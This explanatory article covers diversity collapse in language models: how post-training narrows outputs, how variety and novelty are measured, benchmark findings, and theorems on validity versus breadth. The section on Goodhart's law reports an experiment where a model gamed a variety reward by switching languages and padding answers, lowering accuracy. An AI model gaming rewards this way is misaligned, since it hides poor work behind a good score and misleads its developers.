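# The trade-off between predictability and novelty in language model outputs

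## Background: how a model chooses its words, and what predictability, variety and novelty mean

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer the same question in many ways. Developers train them to be accurate, helpful and pleasant to use, but this training usually also makes their answers more alike. Researchers call this effect mode collapse or, as in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), diversity collapse. Steering a model towards unusual answers, on the other hand, usually makes it less coherent. These two effects make up the trade-off between predictability and novelty.

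A lack of variety in a model's outputs does not hurt someone who asks for the capital of Peru, but it does hurt a novelist who wants ten plots, or a programmer who has the model try a hard problem sixteen times in the hope that one attempt works.

Researchers disagree about what causes the trade-off. Some think no system that learns from examples can avoid it, while others think it comes from the objective that developers optimise in training. Other suspected causes are the people who rate answers, who may prefer familiar ones, and example data from too few sources. Some researchers think little of value has been lost, because most of the missing variety was error.

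### Every reply is a draw

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which is how *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) sets up the problem. A model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible answers to a prompt, and each reply is one draw from it.

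Suppose a model asked for a joke always tells one of the same four, with probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10%. The usual measure of spread is Shannon entropy, which is the sum of each probability times its natural logarithm, with the sign changed. For this model it is 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 1.28 nats, where nats are the unit used with natural logarithms. Raising *e* to the power 1.28 gives about 3.6, the effective number of answers, which means the model is as varied as one that tells 3.6 equally likely jokes. Four jokes at 25% each would score 4, and a single joke would score 1. The idea comes from ecology, where, as *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) explains, a habitat with an effective number of *h* is as diverse as one with *h* equally common species.

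Temperature is a number that a user or developer sets when the model answers, without any retraining. It raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. This changes the probabilities of the four jokes but cannot add a fifth. At a temperature of 0.5, the four probabilities are squared to give 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01. Dividing these by their sum of 0.30 gives about 53, 30, 13 and 3%, and the effective number drops to about 2.9. A temperature of 2 takes square roots and raises the effective number to about 3.9, but usually lowers quality somewhat, since the weak jokes become more likely along with the good ones.

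The example applies temperature to whole jokes. Real systems apply it to each token, because there are too many possible answers to list, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the results can differ. In their example, a sentence is equally likely to start with opening A or opening B. Two sentences start with A, with overall probabilities of 10% and 40%, and two start with B, with 25% each. Applying a temperature of 0.5 to whole sentences raises the share of opening A to 58%, because the most likely sentence starts with A. Applying temperature to each token leaves the openings at 50% each, whatever the temperature.

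### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to the base model Llama 3.1 405B Base. The model names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note about the calendar for 2009, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

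That further training is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect example answers, written by people or by other models, and train the model to predict them token by token. Preference tuning works on whole answers. People or models judge which of two answers is better, and training makes answers like the better one more probable and answers like the worse one less probable. Developers can do this through a reward model, a second network that learns to predict the judgements (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), or directly from the pairs (direct preference optimisation, or DPO). Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program instead of a judge to check the answer, so it suits mathematics and code. According to Lambert, SFT teaches the format of question and answer, preference tuning mostly shapes style, and RLVR raises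 performance where answers are checkable. Developers often add a KL penalty, which penalises the model for diverging from an earlier version of itself, the reference model. A coefficient, β, sets the strength of the penalty.

Most companies publish only the finished model, which makes it hard to see what each training stage does. For its Olmo 3 family, the Allen Institute for AI released the version saved after every stage, along with the training data (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Much of the evidence on where variety disappears comes from this family. Its main lines go from base model to SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, and a variant called RL-Zero goes straight from the base model to RLVR. Other developers order the stages differently, so a finding about the DPO stage of one model may not apply to another. For example, *Represented but misread* (2026) lists Apertus 1.5 8B,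 another fully open model, with reinforcement learning before DPO and a final alignment stage after it.

In the joke example, all post-training moves probability from some jokes to others. A stage that raises the most likely joke from 40% to 90% reduces the effective number of jokes, even if nobody intended it to.

### Predictability, variety and novelty

The predictability of a single answer is its probability under a model of ordinary text. Researchers usually quote the logarithm, so numbers closer to zero mean more predictable text. Zhang and colleagues took a sentence about a company's phone menu and compared continuations by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. A sensible continuation had a log probability of −86, one that mostly repeated the prompt had −23, and a string of garbled names had −229. When 146 crowdworkers rated 100 sentences, quality rose with predictability up to a log probability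 of about −58 and then fell, so both the most and the least predictable text a model can produce are often bad.

Novelty is also a property of a single answer. It is how far the answer departs from what already exists or from what people expect, so it depends on what the answer is compared with. A plot twist that is new to one reader may be stale to another. Variety is how much a set of answers to the same prompt differ from one another, so it requires no outside comparison.

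A model's answers can have either novelty or variety without the other. If a model tells every user the same joke, one nobody has told before, each user hears something new, but a hundred users all hear the same thing. If it picks at random from an old joke book, a hundred users can hear a hundred different jokes, none of them new. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), a study of creative generation, therefore scores novelty on 58,090 single answers and variety on 5,809 sets of ten. The subtitle of *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), a study of websites and "vibe coding" (building software by describing it to an AI tool), makes the same distinction: "How Vibe Coding Trades Collective Diversity for Individual Creativity".

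A loss of variety is also easy to overlook. The web essay *Generative AI mode collapse* argues that the problem persists partly because the default answer looks better than before, while the loss shows only across many outputs. Zhang and colleagues similarly point out that "I don't know" is a good reply in conversation, but a chatbot that gives it on every turn is useless.

### Counting different answers

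The probabilities were known in the joke example, but for a real model researchers draw a sample of answers and measure how much they differ from one another. Karouzos and colleagues, for example, collected 16 answers per prompt. The result depends heavily on what counts as different.

The oldest method counts distinct word sequences. It takes little compute, but it counts a paraphrase as a new answer. Suppose the two most common of the four jokes are the same pun in different words. Counting word sequences still gives four jokes and an effective number of 3.6. Counting by meaning gives three, with probabilities of 70, 20 and 10%, and an effective number of 2.2. Karouzos and colleagues found this gap in practice when they compared the Olmo 3 base model with the fully trained Think version. On story prompts, the trained model's stories were more varied in wording but more alike in meaning.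 The word-sequence score rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the Think version, while a measure of difference in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

That second measure uses sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The most common summary is the average distance between all pairs of answers. Its flaw is that each doubling of variety raises it by less. In a large set with two equally common and wholly different kinds of answer, the average distance is 0.5. With four kinds it is 0.75, and with eight it is 0.875. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding-based measures on sets of 10,000 items whose correct order they knew in advance. The sets differed in how many groups they had, how even the groups were, and how far apart they were. The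 correlation between average distance and the correct order was about half as high on Wikipedia sentences as on simulated data, and average distance did well or badly depending on the embedding network. The best measure, graph entropy, reached a correlation of 0.88.

*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) extends the effective number to sets of texts. The user chooses a similarity function that gives 1 for identical texts and 0 for unrelated ones. The method puts the similarities of all pairs into a matrix, divides it by the number of texts and finds its eigenvalues, which add up to one, like probabilities. The score is the exponential of their entropy. Sixteen identical answers score 1 and sixteen unrelated ones score 16. Two answers with a similarity of 0.5 have eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25, so they count as about 1.75 answers. A hundred replies split 40, 30, 20 and 10 among four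 unrelated jokes score 3.6, as before.

The Vendi score is easy to read, which can make it look more exact than it is. *One Tool, One Taste?* uses a version that gives extra weight to common designs, and reports 12.0 distinct designs among 73 websites. Sorting the same sites into six types gives 6.0 or 8.0, depending on the formula, and comparing only the top of each page gives 16.3. It is safe to conclude only that there are far fewer than 73 designs. The score also doesn't measure quality. Sixteen unrelated strings of gibberish would score close to 16, and Friedman and Dieng advise using the score alongside a separate measure of quality.

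Another approach uses a classifier to judge whether one answer in each pair contradicts or follows from the other. This can catch disagreement between sentences that share nearly all their words. But a model may contradict itself because it represents several opinions or because it is confused. Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3 Think still gave conflicting answers to questions about contested values, but they could not determine which explanation was correct.

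The most direct way to measure variety is to judge whether two answers are really different. According to *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), the benchmark NoveltyBench uses a classifier trained on human labels to group answers that serve the same purpose, then counts the groups. Su and colleagues point out that human judgements of variety are expensive and feasible only for small sets, and that text quality can influence them. Judgements by language models are cheaper, but they vary with the wording of the instructions.

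Each measure has its own blind spot, so *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) assesses variety with a set of metrics fixed in advance rather than a single number. In *One Model, Many Modes*, novelty scores from a language-model judge and from embeddings had a correlation of 0.91 across 60 combinations of model, dataset and method, but they agreed less on individual outputs. Claims that one method yields more varied answers than another are therefore better supported than claims about a particular answer. Karouzos and colleagues also warn that a model could keep a high score on all these measures and still have lost some points of view entirely.

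### When the measure becomes the target

A measure that describes variety well can be a poor training goal. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports an experiment that rewarded a model for distinct four-word sequences as well as for correct answers to competition mathematics problems. The model learned to earn the variety reward by writing in other languages or adding reflections on how hard the problem was. It also got fewer problems right on the first attempt than a model trained without that reward.

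This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Its best-known wording is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) express the law as a simple mathematical model, in which the measure *M* equals the true goal *G* plus a discrepancy ξ. For a chatbot, *M* might be the score from a reward model, *G* the actual quality of the answer and ξ the reward model's error. Optimising hard means keeping only the candidates with the highest *M*.

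The effect of strict selection depends on how often the measure *M* has very large errors. If the goal *G* and the error both follow the bell curve, strict selection is harmless. The link between *M* and *G* weakens very slowly among the top candidates, and *G* keeps rising. If instead the goal has a ceiling and the error follows a power law, under which huge errors are rare but far from negligible, the highest scores go to the candidates with the largest errors. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculations, *G* then climbs at first but falls steeply back to the value of a random pick. They also calculate thresholds for such heavy-tailed errors. With a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, selecting more strictly than the top 49% can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

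This model assumes that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. With bell curves, the outcome stays benign. But they also construct a case where large errors occur mainly when the goal is low, and optimisation then drives the goal to its minimum. This happens faster when the power-law tail is lighter, the reverse of the earlier result, so the shape of the tail alone does not determine the outcome. In language models, the best-known form of the problem is reward over-optimisation, in which the score rises while the answers get worse.

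The discrepancy can be something the designers left out rather than random error. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe a recommender system with four things of value: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The four share a fixed budget, with their squares adding up to at most 100. The highest possible total is 20, with each at 5. Suppose nothing can fall below zero, and the designers score only revenue and engagement because the other two are hard to measure. The optimiser then moves the whole budget to those two, which reach about 7.1 each, and the total falls to about 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that if the optimisation settles, everything left out of the score ends at its lowest possible value.

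### On the frontier or below it

A fall in variety after training can therefore mean two different things. On a chart with variety on the horizontal axis and quality on the vertical axis, the frontier is the line of best achievable quality at each level of variety. Zhang and colleagues describe it as the result of maximizing quality plus λ times entropy, where λ is how much variety matters for the task. It is close to zero for translation and large for open conversation.

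In this version of the earlier example, the four jokes are unrelated to one another, and an ideal judge rates them 8, 8, 6 and 2 out of ten.

| Share of each joke | Average rating | Effective number of jokes |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 30, 20, 10% (the starting point) | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| 25% each | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 41, 41, 15, 2% (the best mix for λ = 2) | 7.6 | 3.0 |
| 50, 50, 0, 0% | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 100, 0, 0, 0% | 8.0 | 1.0 |
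| 0, 0, 100, 0% | 6.0 | 1.0 |

The starting point lies almost exactly on the frontier, so training that moves the model to the λ = 2 mix, or on to an even split between the two best jokes, trades variety for better jokes. No training could increase both variety and joke quality, so the best point depends on what the user wants.

Now suppose the reward model overrates the third joke by three points, perhaps because it is longer. Optimising against that score produces a model that always tells the third joke, which has a true rating of 6.0, and the effective number of jokes falls to 1. Both the average rating and the variety are now lower than at the start. This is a Goodhart failure, and a better score would have avoided it. Even a perfectly accurate rating can cause a milder failure, because it doesn't measure variety. Telling only the first joke and splitting evenly between the first two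 both average 8.0, so a model that ends on the first joke alone has lost half its variety without improving its rating.

The difference between the two cases can be small. If the second joke had been rated 7.9, telling only the first would be a legitimate point at the far end of the frontier, though hardly anyone would deliberately give up half the variety to raise the average rating by 0.05.

Nobody can draw the frontier for a real model, because nobody can list or rate all the possible answers. Researchers can only look for a point better than the model's current one. If a new training method gives more varied answers at the same quality, the old model was below the frontier. If nobody finds such a method, the model may be on the frontier, or the right method may not have been tried.

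## What has been measured: tuned models give more similar answers

### The first controlled comparison

Until 2023, the evidence that preference tuning reduces variety came from a few narrow settings and simple counts of repeated words. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) reported the first controlled comparison. Its models are several generations out of date, so the study is of historical interest, but later researchers have mostly worked on the question it raised.

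The researchers trained LLaMA, a base model from Meta with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to summarise Reddit posts. One version had supervised fine-tuning (SFT) only. The second started from the SFT version and then went through RLHF, with a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. The SFT version was also the reference model for the KL penalty. They drew 16 summaries from each version for each of 500 inputs.

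The RLHF version's summaries were much less varied than the SFT version's, as measured by distinct word sequences and by embeddings. A third measure, based on a classifier that detects contradictions, showed no meaningful difference. GPT-4, used in place of human judges to compare quality, preferred the RLHF summaries to the reference summaries more often than it preferred the SFT summaries to them. This held for Reddit posts and for news articles, which were not part of the training.

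Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. To check whether the reward model alone could explain this, Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries of each post from the SFT version and kept the one with the highest reward. Across posts, these were at least as varied as ordinary SFT summaries on the first two measures, so something in the reinforcement learning must have contributed.

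A stronger KL penalty should have preserved more variety, but it lowered both quality and variety in their experiment. They found no meaningful loss of variety in models trained to follow general instructions. They suspected the measures were inadequate, because they are suited to outputs of about one sentence and RLHF models tend to write longer answers.

Kirk and colleagues guessed that there is a frontier between performance and variety, but that current methods have not reached it. Their comparison starts from the SFT model, so it does not show how much variety SFT had already removed from the base model.

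### Base models against their tuned versions

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the base Llama 3.1 model, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four tuned versions. One was Meta's assistant, and the other three were made with the Tülu 3 recipe, using SFT, DPO, or the full sequence of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

The researchers picked tasks where predictable answers are bad. In the simplest, each model had to generate a random whole number from 0 to 10, and the researchers collected 1,500 valid answers. The base models spread their answers fairly evenly. The tuned models gave 7 far more often than other numbers, and Meta's assistant gave it most of the time. The chi-squared statistic, which grows as counts depart from an even spread, was at least about ten times as high for the tuned models as for the base models. People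 also favour 7 when they try to pick a random number. It was the base models' most common answer too, so tuning seems to have exaggerated an existing bias.

The models then generated ten numbers in a row. Truly random sequences of this kind most often contain three repeats, as did the base models' sequences, but the tuned models' sequences most often contained none. At 70 billion parameters, three of the four tuned versions chose the numbers more evenly overall than the base model, but only because they avoided repeats, which makes the next number easier to guess.

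In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent was a program that could read the model's probabilities and always played the move that beats the model's most likely one. A model that plays rock 90% of the time loses 90% of its rounds to this opponent, while one that chooses each move with equal probability breaks even in the long run. West and Potts scored each model by its percentage of wins minus its percentage of losses, over 500 games of ten rounds. The 70-billion-parameter base model scored −15.0, the SFT version −21.3 and Meta's assistant −50.1. The gap was wider in hide-and-seek, where a perfectly random hider would score 71.4. The base model scored 51.0, the SFT version 6.2 and Meta's assistant −38.0. In these games a lack of variety lowers the score, whereas most studies of variety have to assume that more of it would be useful.

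The evidence on poetry is thinner. Paid online raters compared four-line poems by three of the 70-billion-parameter models, with five poems per model on each of four topics. On each topic, the base model wrote the poem judged most original. It wrote the most preferred poem on only one topic and never the most pleasant, and its poems had a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15. Across all the poems, preference had a correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. These results are only suggestive about creative writing, because there were just 20 poems per model and each win depended on a single poem.

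Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested whether many answers from one model resemble those of a population of different people. They used an earlier experiment in which people picked the colour they most associated with a word such as "chalk", and later picked again. Two people's picks usually differed more than one person's two picks, which suggests that people hold different associations. Murthy and colleagues score a population by the size of the gap between these two differences. The human score, averaged over 199 words, is 15.82.

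They simulated 150 people per model, either by raising the temperature or by adding text before the question, such as an invented identity or a scrambled sentence. No model reached the human score. In a second task, the models answered questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. The researchers used the answers to estimate the probability that a population held more than one concept of the same thing. The human estimate was 69% for politicians and 43% for animals. Only a few models reached the human level, and none of them were preference-tuned.

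Murthy and colleagues also compared pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, one with preference tuning and one without. Preference tuning lowered the score in both tasks, with regression coefficients of −0.495 for colours and −0.079 for similarity, though the Gemma pair was an exception under some conditions. The researchers left out Llama 2, the only true base model, because it gave too many unusable answers in both tasks. Base models are hard to include in such tests because they often do not answer the question. Like Kirk and colleagues' study, theirs therefore mainly shows what happens after instruction tuning.

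### Larger models can be less varied

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) counted how many useful alternatives a user gets by repeating a prompt. They wrote 100 prompts that have many good answers, such as "Tell me a riddle", and took 1,000 more from real conversations with ChatGPT. They then sampled ten answers per prompt from each of 20 tuned models at a temperature of 1.

The benchmark counts two answers as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A story with the same plot and new character names is a repeat. The benchmark's classifier learned this distinction from 1,000 hand-labelled pairs. On 100 further pairs, it agreed with the human labels 79% of the time according to the paper's main text and 71% according to an appendix. At either rate, small gaps between models are weak evidence of a real difference.

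Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 distinct answers out of ten, and GPT-4o averaged 2.88. When the prompt asked for the best car to get in 2023, all five published GPT-4o answers recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid, while eight of the researchers each named a different car. Newer models also repeat answers. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly named Valparaíso, in Chile, when asked for a random city.

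Zhang and colleagues combine variety and quality in one measure, utility. They assume a user who asks for another answer with probability 0.8 each time. A reward model scores each new answer from 1 to 10 for quality, and a repeat earns nothing. Utility is the average of these scores, with later answers counting for less.

| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility (maximum 10) |
|---|---|---|
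| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 3.20 | 3.39 |

In both families, the smallest model gave the most distinct answers. For Llama, this was partly because many of the answers were poor. The 1-billion-parameter model had the most distinct answers in the benchmark but a lower utility than the 405-billion one. Poor answers explain the Gemma result less well, because the 2-billion-parameter model had more distinct answers and a higher utility than the 27-billion one. The trend is also uneven, since the largest Llama gave more varied answers than the 70-billion one.

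Zhang and colleagues tested no base models, so their results show that assistants offer little variety, but not that tuning is the cause. A larger model may also have gone through different post-training from a smaller one, so the benchmark cannot separate the effects of size and post-training. However, three leading models roughly matched the variety of the human group when the researchers kept earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, so the missing answers were within the models' abilities.

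### Similar answers from different companies

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that switching from a repetitive model to another helps less than one might expect. They built Infinity-Chat, a dataset of 26,070 open-ended questions from real chatbot conversations, and put 100 of the questions to more than 70 models, 25 of which they describe in detail. Each model gave 50 answers per question. In 79% of cases, the average embedding similarity among one model's answers to a question was above 0.8, where 1 means identical. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

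Some answers shared whole phrases. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models returned the same motto, word for word, for a self-help page.

The best-known result comes from a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the embeddings of the 1,250 answers in two dimensions and found two groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

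Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) retested this result in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* A two-dimensional map of the embeddings captured only 25 to 41% of the variation in their data, so they had a language model read each answer and record what it compared time to. In 2,150 of the original answers, from 43 models, 90.2% used a river, 4.5% a thief and 3.3% weaving. In 750 new answers from 15 more recent models, 80.5% used a river and 13.6% a weaver. An answer could offer several comparisons. Among the 617 new answers that offered just one, the effective number of comparisons was 1.86.

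The answers therefore contain one dominant idea with many rare ones around it, and no real second cluster. The answers about time are, if anything, more concentrated than the original description suggests. But time is an unusually favourable example, because its answers were among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, which included love, travel and food.

Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared their similarity scores with those of random answers to different questions, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. Two answers to the same question will score much higher even if their ideas differ, because they share a topic and usually a length and tone. When Schaeffer and colleagues measured pairs of answers that addressed the same question with different ideas, such as a river and a thief, the median similarity was 0.70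 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61.2% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models' answers are thus more alike than the shared question explains, with two to three times the share of pairs above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues appear to have revised their paper since, and now describe the random pairs as a reference for the scale and not a matched baseline.

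Infinity-Chat also includes 31,250 human judgements, with 25 people judging each item. People often disagreed about which of two answers was better. Reward models, and language models acting as judges, agreed less with the average human rating on answers of similar quality and on answers that divided the raters. A reward model may therefore give different scores to answers that people like equally, and training with it would then favour one answer without good reason. Some of this drop in agreement is probably statistical, because correlations weaken when the items compared differ little.

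### Alike in meaning, different in form

Most of the evidence for similarity between models depends on embeddings. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared embeddings with 24 other measures, including shared wording, lists and stock opening phrases. It tested 18 models on 279 Infinity-Chat prompts, with at least 30 answers per model for each prompt.

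For every measure they calculated three average distances: between answers from the same model, between answers from different models, and between random answers from the whole pool. Their likeness score is (random − between models) / (random − within a model). A score of 1 means answers from different models are as close to each other as answers from the same model, and 0 means they are no closer than random answers. For embeddings the distances are 0.895 for random pairs, 0.176 between models and 0.101 within a model, so the score is 0.719 / 0.794, or about 0.905.

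| What the measure compares | Likeness between models |
|---|---|
| Whole answers, by embedding | 0.905 |
| Content, sentence by sentence | 0.805 |
| Whether the answer uses lists | 0.700 |
| Length | 0.433 |
| Shared word sequences (the BLEU score) | 0.341 |
| Whether the answer uses headers | 0.242 |
| Opening phrases | 0.115 |

The embedding score is the highest of all 25. Models tend to express similar content, but each has its own wording, layout and way of starting an answer.

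Qiu and colleagues also asked eight people to rate how similar 90 pairs of answers were in meaning and in form. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.417 with the meaning ratings, compared with 0.606 for sentence-by-sentence matching. The correlation between embedding similarity and the form ratings was 0.140, which was not statistically significant. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.852, above the 0.8 threshold for strong convergence, but people gave it 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form.

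An embedding score alone therefore cannot show that two models write alike, and it is only moderate evidence that they express the same ideas. The high sentence-by-sentence score also supports the claim that models share ideas. Similarity in ideas is what matters to a novelist who wants ten plots, because ten layouts of one plot would not help. Similarity in wording and similarity in meaning differed in the same way in the trained Olmo 3 model's stories.

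Trends over time depend even more on the measure. Qiu and colleagues compared one open model per year from each of five families, from 2024 to 2026. The embedding distance between models fell by 10.0%, but the sentence-by-sentence distance rose by 9.6%. Of the 21 measures of distance between models that changed significantly, 14 rose. Within a single model, 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly fell. Newer models repeat themselves more, but on most measures they have not become more like one another. The models in each family also differed in size and architecture from year to year, so these trends cannot be attributed to post-training alone.

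### The missing human baseline

Whether 80% river metaphors is too many depends on how often people would write them. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, dating back to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus. A model that keeps using it may have lost variety in training, or it may be reproducing what people write. Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with online workers but did not use the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

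Zhang and colleagues collected human answers to the 100 prompts they wrote themselves, from eight researchers at the same institution. They expected this group's answers to vary less than the general public's, but they still varied more than those of most of the models. Models could also be compared with a single person instead of a group. As Zhang and colleagues note, one person asked repeatedly for the best car would probably name the same one each time, and some users may want that consistency from an assistant.

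Base models can partly substitute for a human baseline because they learn to predict text that people wrote, so West and Potts's comparisons with base models are more informative about tuning than any comparison among assistants. However, these comparisons cover one family of models and measure the end results of several tuning recipes. Finding the stage at which variety is lost requires following a single model through training, as Karouzos and colleagues did with Olmo 3.

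The similarity between different companies' models is harder to explain. A flaw in one company's reward model could narrow its own models' answers, but it would not lead a competitor's model to the same metaphor. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies may share data sources or train on text written by other companies' models. They could not test either idea because the developers keep their training details private.

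## The view that the trade-off is unavoidable

Models from competing companies may narrow in the same way because no system can learn from examples without narrowing. Two groups of researchers have proved theorems that lend this view some support. One group studies the conflict between validity (producing only correct text) and breadth (covering much of the correct text). The other, which works on the theory of creativity, studies the conflict between novelty and usefulness. The proofs don't rely on reward models or human raters, so if the theorems applied fully to real models, no change in training could remove the trade-off.

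### A game with an unknown language

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) reduces language modelling to a game between an adversary and a generator. A string is any piece of text, and a language is an infinite set of valid strings. The adversary secretly picks one language from a possibly infinite list of candidates. Both players can look up which strings belong to each candidate. The adversary then reveals the valid strings one by one, in any order, and must eventually reveal them all. After each reveal, the generator outputs a string. It wins if, from some step on, every string it outputs is valid and new.

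The generator receives only valid strings and gets no feedback on whether its own strings are valid. In this respect the game resembles the training of a base model, which learns from text that people wrote, without a list of mistakes.

In an older version of the game, from the 1960s, the learner has to name the language. Mark Gold proved that no method can always do this, even for simple families of languages, and Dana Angluin later worked out which lists make it possible. The problem is that a learner who guesses too large a language never finds out, because every string the adversary reveals also fits that language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generating is easier, since one algorithm wins their game for every list whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

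At each step, the algorithm keeps the candidate languages that contain every string revealed so far, then selects those that lie inside every surviving candidate earlier on the list. The selected languages form a chain, each inside the one before. From some step on, the chain includes the true language, and every language further down is a subset of it and so contains only valid strings. The algorithm cannot determine where in the chain the true language is, so it moves down as the game goes on and outputs strings from the lowest language it has reached. It makes errors early in the game, much like hallucinations. It eventually stops making them, but it may draw on an ever thinner part of the true language, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare to mode collapse.

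### How playing safe leads to narrowness

An example with whole numbers in place of strings shows how this happens. One candidate language, called Everything, contains all the positive whole numbers. The others, called Up-to-1, Up-to-2, Up-to-3 and so on, each contain every positive whole number up to their limit and only the powers of two above it. Up-to-9, for instance, contains 1 to 9, then 16, 32, 64 and so on. Everything comes first on the list, followed by the others in order.

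Suppose the true language is Everything, and the adversary alternates between powers of two and other numbers: 1, 3, 2, 5, 4, 6, 8, 7, 16, 9. After these ten steps, Everything still fits, and so do Up-to-9 and every candidate after it. The algorithm goes to the lowest language in its chain, Up-to-9, and outputs 32, the smallest number in it that the adversary has not revealed. When the adversary reveals 10, the algorithm moves to Up-to-10 and again outputs a power of two. This continues forever, so all its later answers are valid, but they are all powers of two, and only 20 of the first million numbers are powers of two.

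A bolder generator could output 11, but that would be an error if the true language were Up-to-10. The adversary can reveal only powers of two for a billion steps, during which the generator cannot tell Everything from Up-to-10. A generator that must eventually stop making errors therefore has to stop guessing numbers like 11 at some point in those steps. The adversary can then reveal 11 and go back to revealing powers of two. However the generator works, the adversary can repeatedly force it back to a thin set of safe answers.

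### Full breadth and validity together

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) replaces this game's unusually hostile adversary with random draws from a fixed distribution that gives every valid string some probability, which is closer to how training data arise. A generator's range is the set of all strings it could produce. A generator is consistent if the chance that its range contains any invalid or already seen string falls to zero as the training data grow. It has breadth if the chance that its range contains every unseen valid string rises to one. The range of a generator with both properties ends up being exactly the set of unseen valid strings.

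Kalavasis and colleagues prove that when Gold's naming game is unwinnable for a list of languages, as it is for most interesting lists, no generator can produce every valid string without also producing invalid ones. Such a generator would make the game winnable. The learner could test whether a string is valid by checking whether the generator could ever produce it, and would then have invalid examples as well as valid ones. Gold had shown that this is enough to identify any language on a countable list.

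This proof requires a program that can decide whether the generator could produce a given string. Kalavasis and colleagues show that such a program exists for every system that writes one token at a time, including language models that call other tools. Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju later constructed a list on which no generator of any kind can have both properties, and further work extended this to a broad class of lists. Even a generator allowed to miss any finite number of valid strings fails on these lists if its range must eventually stop changing.

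A generator can be both consistent and broad in two cases. The first is when the naming game is winnable, as it is for every finite list. The second is when the generator learns from invalid strings as well as valid ones, which works for every countable list. Kalavasis and colleagues take this second result as an argument for post-training with human feedback, since feedback marks some outputs as bad.

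That argument implies that post-training should help models keep their breadth, but the tuned models in the earlier comparisons usually produced less varied outputs. One likely reason is that preference judgements carry different information from the labels in the theorem. A rater who prefers one poem to another is not judging the other invalid, but training still makes the rejected poem less probable. A program that checks mathematical answers supplies labels closer to those the theorem requires.

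### Breadth as a share of the language

Covering every valid string is a strict requirement. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, instead measure what share of the language a generator covers. They put the valid strings in a fixed order and calculate the fraction of the first *N* that the generator ever outputs. The lower density is, roughly, the lowest level to which this fraction keeps returning as *N* grows. In the whole-number example, the algorithm that falls back to powers of two has a density of zero.

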